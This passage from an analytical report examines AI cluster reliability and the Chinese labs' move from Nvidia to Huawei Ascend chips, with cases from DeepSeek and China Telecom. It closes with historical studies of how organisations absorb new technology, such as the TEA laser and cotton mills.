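*SIGMA* reports that the share of chip time in effective use rose from 12% to 94%, an overall gain of 7.9-fold. Better fault handling can't explain all of that, because in March 86% of the chip time was available but only 13% of it was booked for jobs. Some users may have stayed away because the cluster was unreliable, but others may not have been ready to use it.

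### Records on Ascend

The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, which nearly tripled MFU on Huawei's Ascend 910C, also tested training stability. It trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 128 chips for 800 steps, and no step produced invalid numbers or had to be skipped, according to *SLAI T-Rex*. This is good evidence that the software calculates correctly but weak evidence about hardware faults, because the test covered at most 840 million tokens and probably ended before a fault was likely. At Meta's failure rate, 128 chips would run for about 16 days between interruptions, and even at the rate of Microsoft's new accelerators they would run for two days.

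Huawei's own Pangu team has worked at a much larger scale, training a model with 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips (*Pangu Ultra*, 2025). The team writes of stabilising the training, but this refers to a change to the model that prevents sudden jumps in its error. The finished run shows that Huawei's engineers could keep thousands of Ascend chips working together, but not how often the job stopped or how many people it took. An outside lab may find it harder, because DeepSeek reportedly failed to complete a large training run on Ascend in 2025.

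In a test guide for a cluster of 10,000 Chinese-made chips, China Telecom's cloud company, CTyun, promises to detect five types of fault within one minute, locate them within five and resume training within 15. The guide uses a data format from Huawei's MindSpore framework, which suggests that the chips are Ascends. With a failure every three hours, 15-minute recoveries would take up about 8% of the time. At ByteDance, the mean time from locating a CUDA error to restarting was 93 seconds. CTyun sells the service, and its figures don't cover how often faults occur.

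### CloudMatrix384 and the cost of larger domains

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips so that any chip can exchange data with any other at close to full speed. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 GPUs in one rack. Each Ascend chip is about a third as fast as an Nvidia GPU, but Huawei's system has five times as many chips and almost twice the total speed. It also uses about four times as much power.

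This design relies more on the network, because a calculation that fits on one Nvidia GPU may need three Ascend chips, which then have to exchange results. Nvidia's domain fits in a rack, so short copper cables can carry the traffic. Huawei's fills 16 racks and needs optical links, with 6,912 transceivers to convert electrical signals to light and back. Nvidia announced a 256-GPU system with optical links in 2022 but never put it into production. According to Patel and colleagues, it was too expensive, used too much power and was unreliable because of its many transceivers and two layers of switches.

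CloudMatrix384 also has two layers of switches. According to Zuo and colleagues, each server holds eight Ascend chips and seven switch chips, and four further racks hold another 112 switch chips, for a total of 448 switch chips and 384 accelerators. The network performs well when everything works. Sending data to another server reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a millionth of a second of delay. Operators also have to look after two other networks, one that joins several of these systems and one that connects them to the rest of the data centre.

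*UB-Mesh* (2025), a paper by Huawei engineers, estimates how often two network designs for 8,192 chips would fail. A conventional design, which passes traffic through layers of switches, would have 633 network failures a year, or one every 13.8 hours. Optical links would cause 574 of these. Huawei's alternative connects neighbouring chips directly, mostly with copper, and would fail 89 times a year, or once every 98.5 hours. These totals add up estimates for individual parts and were not measured on a running cluster.

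Availability also depends on how quickly operators respond:

$$\text{availability} = \frac{\text{time between failures}}{\text{time between failures} + \text{time to repair}}$$

| Network | 75-minute repair | 13-minute repair |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, mostly optical | 91.6% | 98.5% |
| Direct links, mostly copper | 98.8% | 99.8% |

The 75-minute figure comes from Huawei's records. The 13-minute figure is based on the assumption that a monitoring tool finds a fault within ten minutes and then moves the job within three. The 98.5% comes from putting the faster repair time into the same formula, and Huawei doesn't report it. That result suggests that good operations could make up for almost all of the optical network's weakness.

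In a larger domain, each chip failure can also take more chips out of use. If a job splits its matrices over 64 chips, one dead chip makes the group unusable until someone replaces it or the software works around it. With 0.1% of chips out of service, the chance that all 64 are working is 0.999⁶⁴, or 94%. For a job that needs all 384 chips, the chance falls to 68%. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) simulated 15 days of training at Llama 3's failure rate and assumed that replacing a broken GPU takes three to five days. For 81% of the simulated period, more than 0.1% of the GPUs were out of service. At three times the failure rate, the availability of 64-chip groups dropped to 80%.

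Google has shown that operators can manage very large domains. Its Ironwood system joins about 9,200 TPUs in one domain and has 2,304 host processors. Even if each host worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would be working at once only about 10% of the time. Google handles this with a layer of optical switches that can route around failed hosts, and with some spare capacity. It has had several generations of TPU systems to develop this approach.

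Huawei plans larger domains of 8,192 chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that full-speed links between all of them would be impractical, so nearby chips will get more bandwidth than distant ones. At the Hot Chips conference in 2025, Huawei presented a plan with a spare rack that takes over when another fails, and with links that resend lost data. Its slides list 100 times as long between failures as a design goal, not a result.

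### Do operators matter when the chips are the same?

SemiAnalysis's ClusterMAX scheme rates companies that rent out GPU clusters. Most of these companies rent the same few models of Nvidia GPU, so the ratings give some idea of how much the operator matters. Of the 84 providers in the November 2025 edition, only CoreWeave reached the top tier, Platinum. Five were Gold, 12 Silver and 19 Bronze, and the remaining 47 got no medal. In *GPU Cloud Reviews*, SemiAnalysis describes Bronze providers as meeting its minimum standard, often with inconsistent support or weaknesses in their networks.

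Customers also pay more for well-run clusters. In SemiAnalysis's interviews with users, CoreWeave was the only provider that consistently charged a premium. A 2026 update to the ratings adds that a cluster with a lower price often costs more overall, because of differences in reliability, networking, storage and support that specifications and one-off speed tests miss.

However, the ratings don't measure operating skill alone. The ten criteria include price, security, business partnerships and whether GPUs are available to rent, as well as reliability and monitoring. SemiAnalysis also grades providers against one another, and its tiers don't correspond to specific levels of goodput, so a Bronze provider might still run a job well.

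Changes within a single cluster are better evidence, because the chips stay the same. *Guard* reports shorter training steps, and Nvidia's *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes a service that traces each failure to the component that caused it and excludes that machine when the job restarts. The service made the time between failures 3.3 times as long. By the checkpoint formula, a job that had been losing 15% of its time would lose about 8%. These are developers' reports on their own tools, and other improvements may have helped, but the gains are large enough that operating skill probably accounts for much of them.

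### What a runbook can hold

Operators write down much of this skill in runbooks, which list the steps for each kind of fault, and build it into monitoring software. Huawei's *Operator-Level Online Recovery* is an example. When the network between its chips fails, the communication library first resends the data. If that doesn't work, the software restarts the affected processes. An operator can follow this procedure without having seen the fault before.

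Automatic checks are also easy to pass on. ByteDance's software inspects network parts every 30 seconds and GPUs every 10, where a standard setup would wait about ten minutes for a time-out. Even a decision made under uncertainty can become a rule. If ByteDance's system can't tell which machine caused a hang, it removes the whole group of about eight, although usually only one or two are faulty. Losing six good machines out of more than a thousand wastes less computing time than leaving the rest idle during a search.

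A runbook can't cover a fault that nobody has seen before. ByteDance's engineers traced a drop in MFU to Nvidia's diagnostic tool, which had removed a limit on the GPUs' clock speed and so made them run slower. Microsoft's engineers found, with help from a language model, that data files from earlier jobs were filling the hosts' memory and slowing new jobs at random moments. The remedy was to clear the memory before each run, which takes one line in a runbook, but the engineers had to find the cause before they could write that line.

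Such discoveries are more frequent on new hardware. Microsoft found that many faults on its accelerators had no clear error code, and that new ones appeared as the maker updated the hardware and software. Yu's device faults on Ascend had codes, but the codes didn't identify the cause. Microsoft's platform turns each fault it identifies into a detection rule, and the share of hardware failures it handled without human help rose from 43% in March 2025 to 98% in July. vivo's engineers also update their diagnostic tools after each new failure.

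A buyer of Nvidia GPUs can start with many rules that other operators have worked out, or rent from a provider whose staff know them. But ByteDance reports that diagnostic tools lag behind each new generation of GPU, so a familiar stack doesn't remove the problem. A buyer of a less common chip has fewer rules to start from and must find more faults itself or rely on the chip maker's engineers.

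## Moving to Huawei's Ascend chips, 2025 to 2026

Huawei's engineers have worked with Chinese labs since early 2025 to move AI models from Nvidia GPUs to Ascend chips. The labs managed inference first and post-training next. In November 2026 China Telecom presented a model that it had pre-trained on Ascend and that ranked third in two Chinese tests. The evidence is uneven because companies describe their successes in detail, while the best-known failure became public only through unnamed sources.

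### DeepSeek's failed training run

DeepSeek's models have run on Ascend since shortly after the company released R1, its reasoning model, in January 2025. On 28 January Huawei's senior management told its cloud division to support DeepSeek quickly, and the two companies worked together over the Lunar New Year holiday. Cailianshe's *国芯训练国模* (2026) quotes this account from a book by Fang Xingdong of Zhejiang University.

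Training went much worse. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train R2, R1's planned successor, on Ascend instead of Nvidia chips. The newspaper's sources described unstable performance, slow links between chips and shortcomings in CANN, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model on Huawei*. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's data centres, but DeepSeek never completed a successful training run on Ascend. It went back to Nvidia GPUs for training and kept Ascend for inference.

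Of these problems, only the shortcomings in CANN are clearly a software problem. Slow links are mostly a hardware limit, and instability can come from either hardware or software. DeepSeek's engineers had already worked around slow links on Nvidia's H800, so a lack of general skill probably doesn't explain the failure. But they knew the H800 far better than Ascend, and Huawei's visiting engineers could not make up for that in time.

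The report that DeepSeek failed to train R2 on Ascend chips relies on three unnamed people. One source close to the project blamed the trouble with Ascend for R2 missing its planned May launch, but an earlier report had attributed the delay to a shortage of Nvidia GPUs in China. Nobody outside DeepSeek and Huawei can say how many weeks DeepSeek lost because of Ascend, or how far the training run got before it failed.

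### Huawei opens CANN

About a week before the *Financial Times* story, Huawei announced that it would make CANN open source. In September 2025 it said it would do this by the end of the year for the version that supports the Ascend 910B and 910C. Huawei promised to publish the source code of most of CANN, but only open interfaces for the compiler.

With the source code, outside engineers can repair a faulty kernel themselves, as Yu did with the vLLM plug-in, instead of waiting for Huawei. Like Google's TPU users, they still can't repair the compiler.

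Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has argued that software ecosystems are built by use. This fits the history of CUDA, whose closed libraries became reliable because so many people ran them. It also means that opening CANN could not be enough, because Huawei needed customers who would run large jobs on Ascend, find the faults and keep using it. Most Chinese labs already had Nvidia GPUs that worked.

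### Post-training in Shenzhen and inference at Z.ai

By June 2026 Huawei had trained its own Pangu models on Ascend, and China Telecom had used Ascend for its TeleChat models. But none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* in the *South China Morning Post*, reported that Chinese chip makers were doing well in inference but struggling with training.

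Feng's article was about a partial exception, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The Shenzhen government announced that the work ran on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The institute nearly tripled its MFU and later published the detailed timings behind that gain, so this case is better documented than most.

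Post-training is a smaller test than pre-training. The institute started from a finished model, processed far less text and used an eighth as many chips as China Telecom's later run. It also worked with Huawei, and James describes Huawei's team as leading the project.

In August 2026 a second leading lab, Z.ai of Beijing, served its GLM-5.3-Flash model on domestic chips. This shows that a model can reach users without Nvidia hardware, but not how well the lab could train one without it. In November the Chinese technology site 量子位 reported that a leading open model, which it didn't name, was using on the order of 100,000 domestic chips to handle online requests (*8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开*, 2026).

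### What DeepSeek and Huawei supply each other

DeepSeek returned to Ascend as Huawei's partner. According to Shan and Patel, Huawei supplies the chips and native software, and in return DeepSeek supplies models and the engineers who make the chips useful for running those models.

A chip maker learns which parts of its software to fix when a demanding model runs on its chips. A kernel library has hundreds of operations, too many to tune equally well. When DeepSeek's engineers profile a real service, they find the few operations that slow it down and can rewrite those themselves.

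On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek published Ascend versions of six tools, including TileLang, the kernel language described earlier. DeepGEMM multiplies matrices in short number formats, DeepEP sends tokens to experts on other chips, and FlashMLA is a fast kernel for the type of attention DeepSeek's models use. The other two are TileKernels and DeepSelect. Labs that already build on the Nvidia versions now have far fewer kernels to write for Ascend. Other Chinese labs also benefit because they copy DeepSeek's designs. China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview, for example, uses two of DeepSeek's attention methods.

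Huawei's chips vary more than Nvidia's, which adds to the tuning work. According to Shan and Patel, only a fraction of Huawei's processor dies and memory stacks meet the target specification. Huawei therefore sells the Ascend 950 in many versions, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. Shan and Patel tested a version with 28 matrix cores. A kernel that splits a job to suit one version may divide it badly on another, so engineers have to test each version or write kernels that adapt to the differences.

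TechNode reported that DeepSeek released its inference engine, DeepInfer, on 20 October. On 1 December DeepSeek added the production code that runs V4.1 Flash on Ascend, including changes to kernels, communication, memory use and scheduling. One scheduling change lets the software prepare the next batch of requests while the chips are still working on the current one, so the chips don't have to wait for the host processor.

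The published figures depend heavily on reusing stored results. In long conversations, and in tasks where an AI agent calls the model many times, most of the input repeats text the model has already processed. DeepSeek's system stores the results for that text, in some cases for more than 72 hours, and reuses them. On Ascend, 97.2% of the input came from this cache, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026). With an average input of about 98,400 tokens, the chips processed only about 2,800 new tokens per request. At a hit rate of 90%, they would process about 9,800, or 3.6 times as many.

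A company that copies DeepSeek's code will not automatically get the same cache. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the Chinese institute CCID, told *Science and Technology Daily* (*DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速*, 2026) that DeepSeek had not yet published some parts that a full online service needs, including the distributed cache and the software that balances requests between copies of the model. Other companies can still learn a lot from the release, but they would have to build or find substitutes for these parts before they could match DeepSeek's revenue per chip.

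### Xing4.1-Preview

China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, released the weights of Xing4.1-Preview in November 2026. The model has 285 billion parameters, uses 17 billion of them for each token and accepts inputs of up to a million tokens. Its developers pre-trained it on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips, according to their technical report, *TeleChat to Xing4* (Hu, Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They used Huawei's MindSpore framework instead of PyTorch. Huawei and the Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus collaborated on the project.

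The developers chose a model design that suits the chip. The 910C is strong at matrix multiplication but weaker at element-by-element work and at reading its main memory. Every layer of a model adds operations that the chip handles less well, such as normalisation and the routing of tokens to experts. The team therefore compared a model with 60 layers and experts of width 1,536 to one with 45 layers and experts of width 2,048, which has the same total number of expert parameters. The 45-layer version trained about 10% faster. This approach avoids some of the difficulty of porting, but it doesn't help a lab that wants to move an existing model to Ascend.

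The team also stopped passing work down a chain of chips. In a four-stage chain that splits each batch into eight pieces, chips spend 27% (3/11) of the time waiting for the chain to fill and empty. Now chips within a Huawei supernode, which are connected by fast links, split up the parameters of every layer and collect them just before they need them. Chips in different supernodes, which are connected by slower links, exchange only the corrections from training.

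The developers timed these changes on 1,024 chips with inputs of 262,144 tokens:

| Change, each added to the one before | Time per training step |
|---|---|
| Chain of four stages | 36.4 seconds |
| Parameters shared within supernodes, no chain | 31.8 seconds |
| One chip per matrix does the optimiser's calculation, which several chips used to repeat | 28.9 seconds |
| Backward pass for the block-selecting part of sparse attention runs after each layer | 24.5 seconds |

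Together these made a step 1.49 times as fast. Removing the chain gave a 14.5% gain. 量子位 reports 16.1%, which is the result if the step times are rounded to 36 and 31 seconds.

Some losses grew with the number of chips. Logging and monitoring programs compete with the training job for the host processors' cores. When the team reserved separate cores for training, throughput rose by 1–2% on 512 chips and by 5–10% on 8,192. A buyer who tested Ascend on a few hundred chips would have missed most of this loss.

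The team gave broader figures in a livestream that 量子位 summarises. Its earlier work on Ascend let it start at 60% of the efficiency of Nvidia chips with the same rated speed, and it eventually reached 93%. That is a gain of 55%, but 量子位 puts the gain from all the changes to the training system at 15–30%. Faster kernels may account for the rest, or the two figures may measure different things. Neither figure has a published method. Because the 93% compares chips of equal rated speed, it doesn't mean that a 910C does 93% as much work as a current Nvidia GPU, which is several times faster.

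Accounts of the cluster's reliability also differ. 云 (2026) reports in *国芯训国模，真交卷了* that only 81.8% of the cluster was effectively available when it started up, a loss of more than four hours a day, and that the team raised this to 99.1%. Before handover, engineers inspected the computing, network and storage equipment for six types of hidden fault and found more than 150 problems. 量子位 puts the final figure at "above 96%" and says that recovery from a fault fell from three hours to minutes. The higher figure may come from a later month or a looser definition. Either would be a large improvement, since even 96% availability gives 17% more computing time than 81.8% from the same chips.

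Members of the team said that switching to a Chinese framework reset their accumulated knowledge to zero, because almost all academic experience is with CUDA and they had to reproduce each step themselves. They are now training a model with a trillion parameters, which has exposed faults that did not show up in the 285-billion-parameter model. At one point the larger model had a lower training error but did worse in tests. The cause was a difference of about 1% between the calculations in the training and inference code, which had not caused problems in the smaller model. The engineers compared the two versions layer by layer until the results matched to within 8 parts in 100 million.

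The technical report has no test scores for the model. The available scores come from SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, in its November 2026 rankings:

| Test | Xing4.1-Preview | Rank | Nearest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 96.2 | Joint third, with Tencent's Hy3 | 96.6 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash |
| Coding | 73.3 | Third | About 63 for the July version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in fourth place |

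The agent scores are so close to 100 that the test hardly separates the best models. The coding result is more informative, because the ten-point gap to fourth place is hard to explain by chance. But the models tied for first on the agent test are the smaller ones in their makers' ranges, and neither Chinese article compares Xing4.1-Preview with the leading American models. The scores support only the conclusion that a model pre-trained on Ascend can compete with mid-sized models from the best Chinese labs.

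The model's weights are public, so anyone can check how capable it is, but the weights don't show which chips it was trained on. For that, outsiders depend on China Telecom and Huawei, which both benefit if people believe it was trained on Ascend chips. Huawei's announcement, relayed in 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026), also gives the number of chips as 8,192. The technical report makes the claim of Ascend training easier to believe because it describes specific failures to use the chips well, with timings.

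### The plan to train DeepSeek V5

DeepSeek reportedly plans to try training on Ascend again. On 3 November 2026, STAR Market Daily reported that the company would train its next model, V5, on Huawei's chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Cailianshe specified that the chips would be used for pre-training. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, named the Ascend 950 as the core hardware.

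These reports are probably not independent, because STAR Market Daily's article is on Cailianshe's website and both cite unnamed people in the industry. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei had publicly confirmed the plan by early December, and no later report had added to it. The phrase "core training hardware" is also consistent with DeepSeek using Nvidia GPUs for experiments or part of the work.

The plan is plausible, given what the two companies have built together. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's stack by 2028 or even 2027, and call Huawei's ecosystem already mature. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was more reserved about the hardware, telling investors in November that Huawei's technology was about two years behind, according to HardverFokusz.hu. Even if DeepSeek ported its software perfectly, the chips would be slower, so it would need more of them or more time.

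V5 would be the closest thing to a repeat of the R2 experiment, with the same lab and the same chip maker. Since 2025 Huawei has changed the chip, the interconnect and much of CANN, and DeepSeek's engineers have spent many months writing kernels for Ascend, so it would be hard to tell which of these explained a success. A second failure would be more informative, because it would show that even this much preparation was not enough for pre-training at the largest scale.

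### Has the barrier fallen?

The cases differ in difficulty, in the help that the labs had and in the quality of the evidence:

| Case | Kind of work | Help from the chip maker | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R2, 2025 | Training, abandoned | Huawei engineers on site | Three unnamed people |
| Shenzhen institute, June 2026 | Post-training | Huawei-led team | Developers' paper, with timings |
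| Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, August 2026 | Inference | Unclear | Limited |
| Xing4.1-Preview, November 2026 | Pre-training | Huawei helped build the training system | Developers' paper and public weights |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, December 2026 | Inference | Partnership with Huawei | Published code and the company's own live figures |
| DeepSeek V5, planned for 2027 | Pre-training | Partnership with Huawei | Unnamed industry sources |

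On an optimistic reading, Chinese engineers have largely overcome the barrier. They went from an abandoned training run to a competitive pre-trained model in little more than a year, and they have published much of what they learned. Liu Dingding, quoted by Chu, describes DeepSeek's release as a set of verified engineering solutions that others can use free of charge. Huawei said in September 2026 that developers had trained more than 40 models natively on Ascend and CANN, according to 量子位. That figure would be stronger evidence if it came with the models' sizes and the number that Huawei trained itself.

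A more cautious reading is that a few firms overcame the barrier with exceptional staff and a lot of help. China Telecom and Huawei had worked together for three years and four generations of models, according to 云, and they are now developing the next major version of MindSpore together. The Shenzhen institute also worked with Huawei. Alibaba's Qwen team is training its next model on chips from T-Head, according to a November headline in 第一财经, but T-Head is Alibaba's own chip unit. Yu had no such partnership and needed twelve patches to get two inference jobs running on one machine.

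The known cases probably make the move look easier than it is. A lab that gives up on Ascend has little reason to publish a paper about it, and may not want to embarrass a supplier that the government favours. Outsiders know about R2 only because three people spoke to a newspaper, and other abandoned attempts may never have been reported.

The two readings differ mainly on whether Huawei's help can reach many customers. Huawei has a limited number of engineers, so if every large training job needs a team of them for months, only a few customers can get that support. Published code can replace visiting engineers, but mainly for labs whose models resemble DeepSeek's or China Telecom's. It is already doing so for inference. In training, however, every lab changes its model's design and runs into new faults, as China Telecom did when it scaled up to a trillion parameters.

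On this evidence, the barrier to serving a popular open model on Ascend is now low, but the barrier to pre-training a new one without Huawei's direct help is still high. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on a domestic cluster, which could weaken the conclusion about pre-training if its own engineers did most of the work. The clearest test would be whether a mid-sized lab could train a competitive model by following China Telecom's published methods, with no Huawei team on site.

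### Renting Ascend chips outside China

Users in other countries can now run into the same problem. In June 2026 the president of Huawei's cloud business in Latin America said the company was considering deploying Ascend chips there, according to Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026). In November a data centre on China's southern coast, which cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million), began running Ascend 950DT chips for foreign customers, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Huawei Cloud put its Ascend 950 cluster service on sale overseas on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

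How much a foreign customer has to learn depends on what it buys. A company that pays per token to use a model in a Chinese data centre only sends and receives text, so the chip makes no difference to its code. A company that rents a cluster to run or train its own model has to port its code to CANN, but it avoids some of the work of running the hardware because Huawei Cloud's staff replace broken machines and monitor the network.

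When Huawei launched its Ascend 950 cluster service in September, the head of Huawei Cloud said that training could run stably for 40 days and resume within ten minutes of a fault, according to 东方财富网's *华为灵衢昇腾950智算集群服务全球上线* (2026). On a large job, "stably" can't mean without interruption, because a 40-day run would stop about 345 times at the rate Meta recorded on 16,384 GPUs. Huawei gave no cluster size with the promise, and a small job might well run for weeks without a fault.

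Renting also makes it cheaper to test whether a port will work. A lab can rent a few chips for a month, run its own model and compare the answers with those from its Nvidia version before committing to a larger order. If the test fails, the lab loses a month's rent and some engineers' time, but it isn't left owning the chips. Small tests can miss problems that grow with scale, though. China Telecom's losses from the host processors were slight on 512 chips and several times larger on 8,192.

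Foreign customers will probably get less help than Chinese labs have had. DeepSeek's code is available to them, but much of the practical advice is in Chinese, and Huawei's engineers are mostly in China. There is also a legal risk. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned companies that using the Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D could breach American export rules. The warning predates the 950 and doesn't name it, but a company that sells to American customers or depends on American suppliers may decide that cheaper or more available chips are not worth the legal risk.

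## How long organisations take to absorb new hardware, and why

Without resident engineers from the chip maker, a buyer can make its chips useful only as fast as its own staff learn. Sociologists and economists studied this learning problem long before AI chips existed, and the published dates of recent clusters give a rough idea of how long it takes.

### What manuals leave out

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, which he summed up in 1966 by writing that we can know more than we can tell. One of his examples is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers towards the side of the fall, and the curve brings the bicycle upright. Polanyi worked out that, for a given tilt, the sharpness of the curve has to vary with 1/v², where v is the speed, so at half the speed the curve must be four times as sharp. Cyclists follow this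 rule without knowing it, and memorising it does not teach someone to ride.

Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974) traces how physicists in British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. At that pressure an electric discharge through the gas tends to collapse into a spark, so the laser has to fire a pulse too short for a spark to form. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the design in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

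In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to. He interviewed their members and later those of five North American laboratories that had helped to pass on the technique. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Two people told Collins of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

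Even direct contact often failed at first, because the laboratories with working lasers didn't know which details mattered. One of them passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise, and the laboratory that received the equations couldn't make the electrodes. Meanwhile another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that a conversation between the British laboratories could have saved six months and £2,000.

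Some of the missing knowledge was secret rather than tacit. Many of the laboratories saw one another as competitors, and a scientist might answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing more. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article always contained enough to prove the authors had built the device but never enough for a reader to build one. Collins therefore can't say how much of this knowledge people were unable to write down and how much they chose to withhold.

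He also warns that he picked a field that suited his argument. The technique was so new that few physicists had learned it during their training, and he doesn't rule out that someone could build the laser from print. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs and part numbers. Even so, one American laboratory that followed it began by phoning the authors to check the tolerances. DeepSeek's code and China Telecom's technical report are closer to that article than to the early ones, but their readers may still need to check details with the people who wrote them.

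How much a newcomer gets from such material also depends on what it already knows. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it commercially, and argue that this ability comes mainly from prior related knowledge. They cite, among other evidence, an experiment in which students who already knew Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students for whom LISP was their first programming language. By the same reasoning, a team that knows CUDA should learn Ascend's tools faster than one that does not, although some of its habits will be wrong for the new chip.

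Cohen and Levinthal doubt that a firm can simply buy the capacity to absorb new technology. New experts have to learn the firm's own systems, and research that Cohen and Levinthal cite found considerable delays before new technical staff fitted in. One expert who can read the chip maker's documentation isn't enough, because colleagues need some background to use what the expert passes on. In the extreme case, which they call lockout, a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may no longer see which developments matter, and catching up costs more the longer it waits. This is an argument for buying a small cluster early, even if a better chip is due next year, so that engineers have something to learn on.

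Their theory doesn't predict how many months learning takes. They tested it on firms' research spending, not on how long teams take to get a cluster working. New AI hardware also makes some existing knowledge obsolete, as AMD's change of instruction set for the MI455X will.

### The same machines in different cotton mills

The cotton industry has a much longer record of machines moving between countries. Britain opened its first modern spinning factory in 1771, then tried to keep the technology at home by banning the emigration of skilled artisans until 1825 and most exports of machinery until 1842. Even so, according to Clark (1987), in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?*, France had a modern mill by 1778, the Ruhr by 1784, the United States by 1791 and Russia by 1793. By 1825 about 2,000 British artisans had moved to continental Europe despite the ban.

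Building a competitive cotton industry took far longer than getting a first mill to work. In 1911 Britain still owned 40% of the world's factory cotton spindles and supplied 81% of net exports of cotton yarn and cloth, although its wages were higher than those of every rival outside North America. By then, access to machines no longer explained Britain's lead, because most mills outside North America bought their equipment from Britain. Many hired British managers too. In 1895, 27 of the 55 mill managers in Bombay were British.

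Clark compared how many machines each worker tended. He counted a loom as one machine and a ring spindle as 0.011 of one, in proportion to the labour each needed in Britain. He also gives the yarn that one spindle produced per hour, shown here relative to England:

| Country or region, around 1910 | Weekly wage | Machines per worker | Yarn per spindle per hour (England = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England | $8.80 | 2.97 | 92 (whole United States) |
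| England | $5.00 | 2.04 | 100 |
| Germany | $3.80 | 1.28 | Not given |
| Greece | $1.38 | 0.46 | Not given |
| Japan | $0.80 | 0.53 | 96 |
| India | $0.78 | 0.50 | 86 |
| China | $0.54 | 0.48 | 79 |

By Clark's estimate, one New England worker did as much as 1.5 British workers, 2.3 German workers or nearly six Greek, Japanese, Indian or Chinese workers. But the machines produced almost as much everywhere. An Indian spindle produced 86% as much yarn per hour as an English one, though Indian mills used four times as many people per machine. Low-wage mills made up for low output per worker by hiring more workers.

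For AI hardware, the equivalent of Clark's gap is in engineers per chip, not in MFU. If clusters worked like cotton mills, a country with less productive engineers could still keep its chips busy by hiring more engineers. That probably works for routine tasks such as replacing failed servers, but extra engineers can't fix a silent fault in a kernel if none of them understands it.

Clark argues that low-wage countries had not failed to absorb the technology. He finds that inexperience explains little. In the American South, women with ten to twenty years in the mills earned only 39% more than women with one or two years. Even if the average Chinese worker had 1.5 years of experience and the average New England worker 15, the difference would account for only 8% of the gap between them. The southern mills had grown by 9.4% a year and recruited hill farmers with no factory experience, yet their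 workers tended more machines than British workers. Poles, Greeks and Italians also worked efficiently in New England, although mills in their home countries needed three to six times as many workers per machine. Clark therefore blames something in the local environment, which he calls culture, and quotes visitors to India who said that workers could tend more machines but refused.

Other historians dispute the explanation more than the figures. Clark and Susan Wolcott later argued that organised workers in Bombay had resisted heavier workloads. *Unions, Wages and Labour Productivity* (Gupta, 2006) tested this with records of individual mills from every textile region of India between 1889 and 1933. Bombay had the most militant workers, but it needed fewer people to run a given set of machines than regions where unions were weak, the opposite of what would be expected if unions caused the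 overstaffing. Gupta estimates that in 1929, after a decade of strikes, Bombay's workers were 48% more efficient than those in regions outside the two main textile cities.

Gupta argues that higher wages gave managers a reason to use labour carefully. The published version, *Wages, unions, and labour productivity* (2010), adds that surplus farm labour kept wages low, which let poor management survive. *Human Beings Are Too Cheap in India*, an article on the Bombay mills, also emphasises the owners' strategies.

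A modern experiment gives the management explanation some support. *Does Management Matter?* describes how economists gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms and compared them with plants that got less help. The new practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year, which is far too little to close a sixfold gap. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) found that by 2017 managers had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because the people who knew them had left.

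The dispute matters for chips because the explanations call for different remedies. Visiting engineers can teach missing skills, though the operator may lose those skills when the trained staff leave. The engineers can do much less for an operator whose managers have no reason to run the cluster well.

### Clusters on a familiar stack

A fair comparison of AI clusters requires the dates when each cluster's hardware became available, first handled a large run, reached steady use and produced a finished model.

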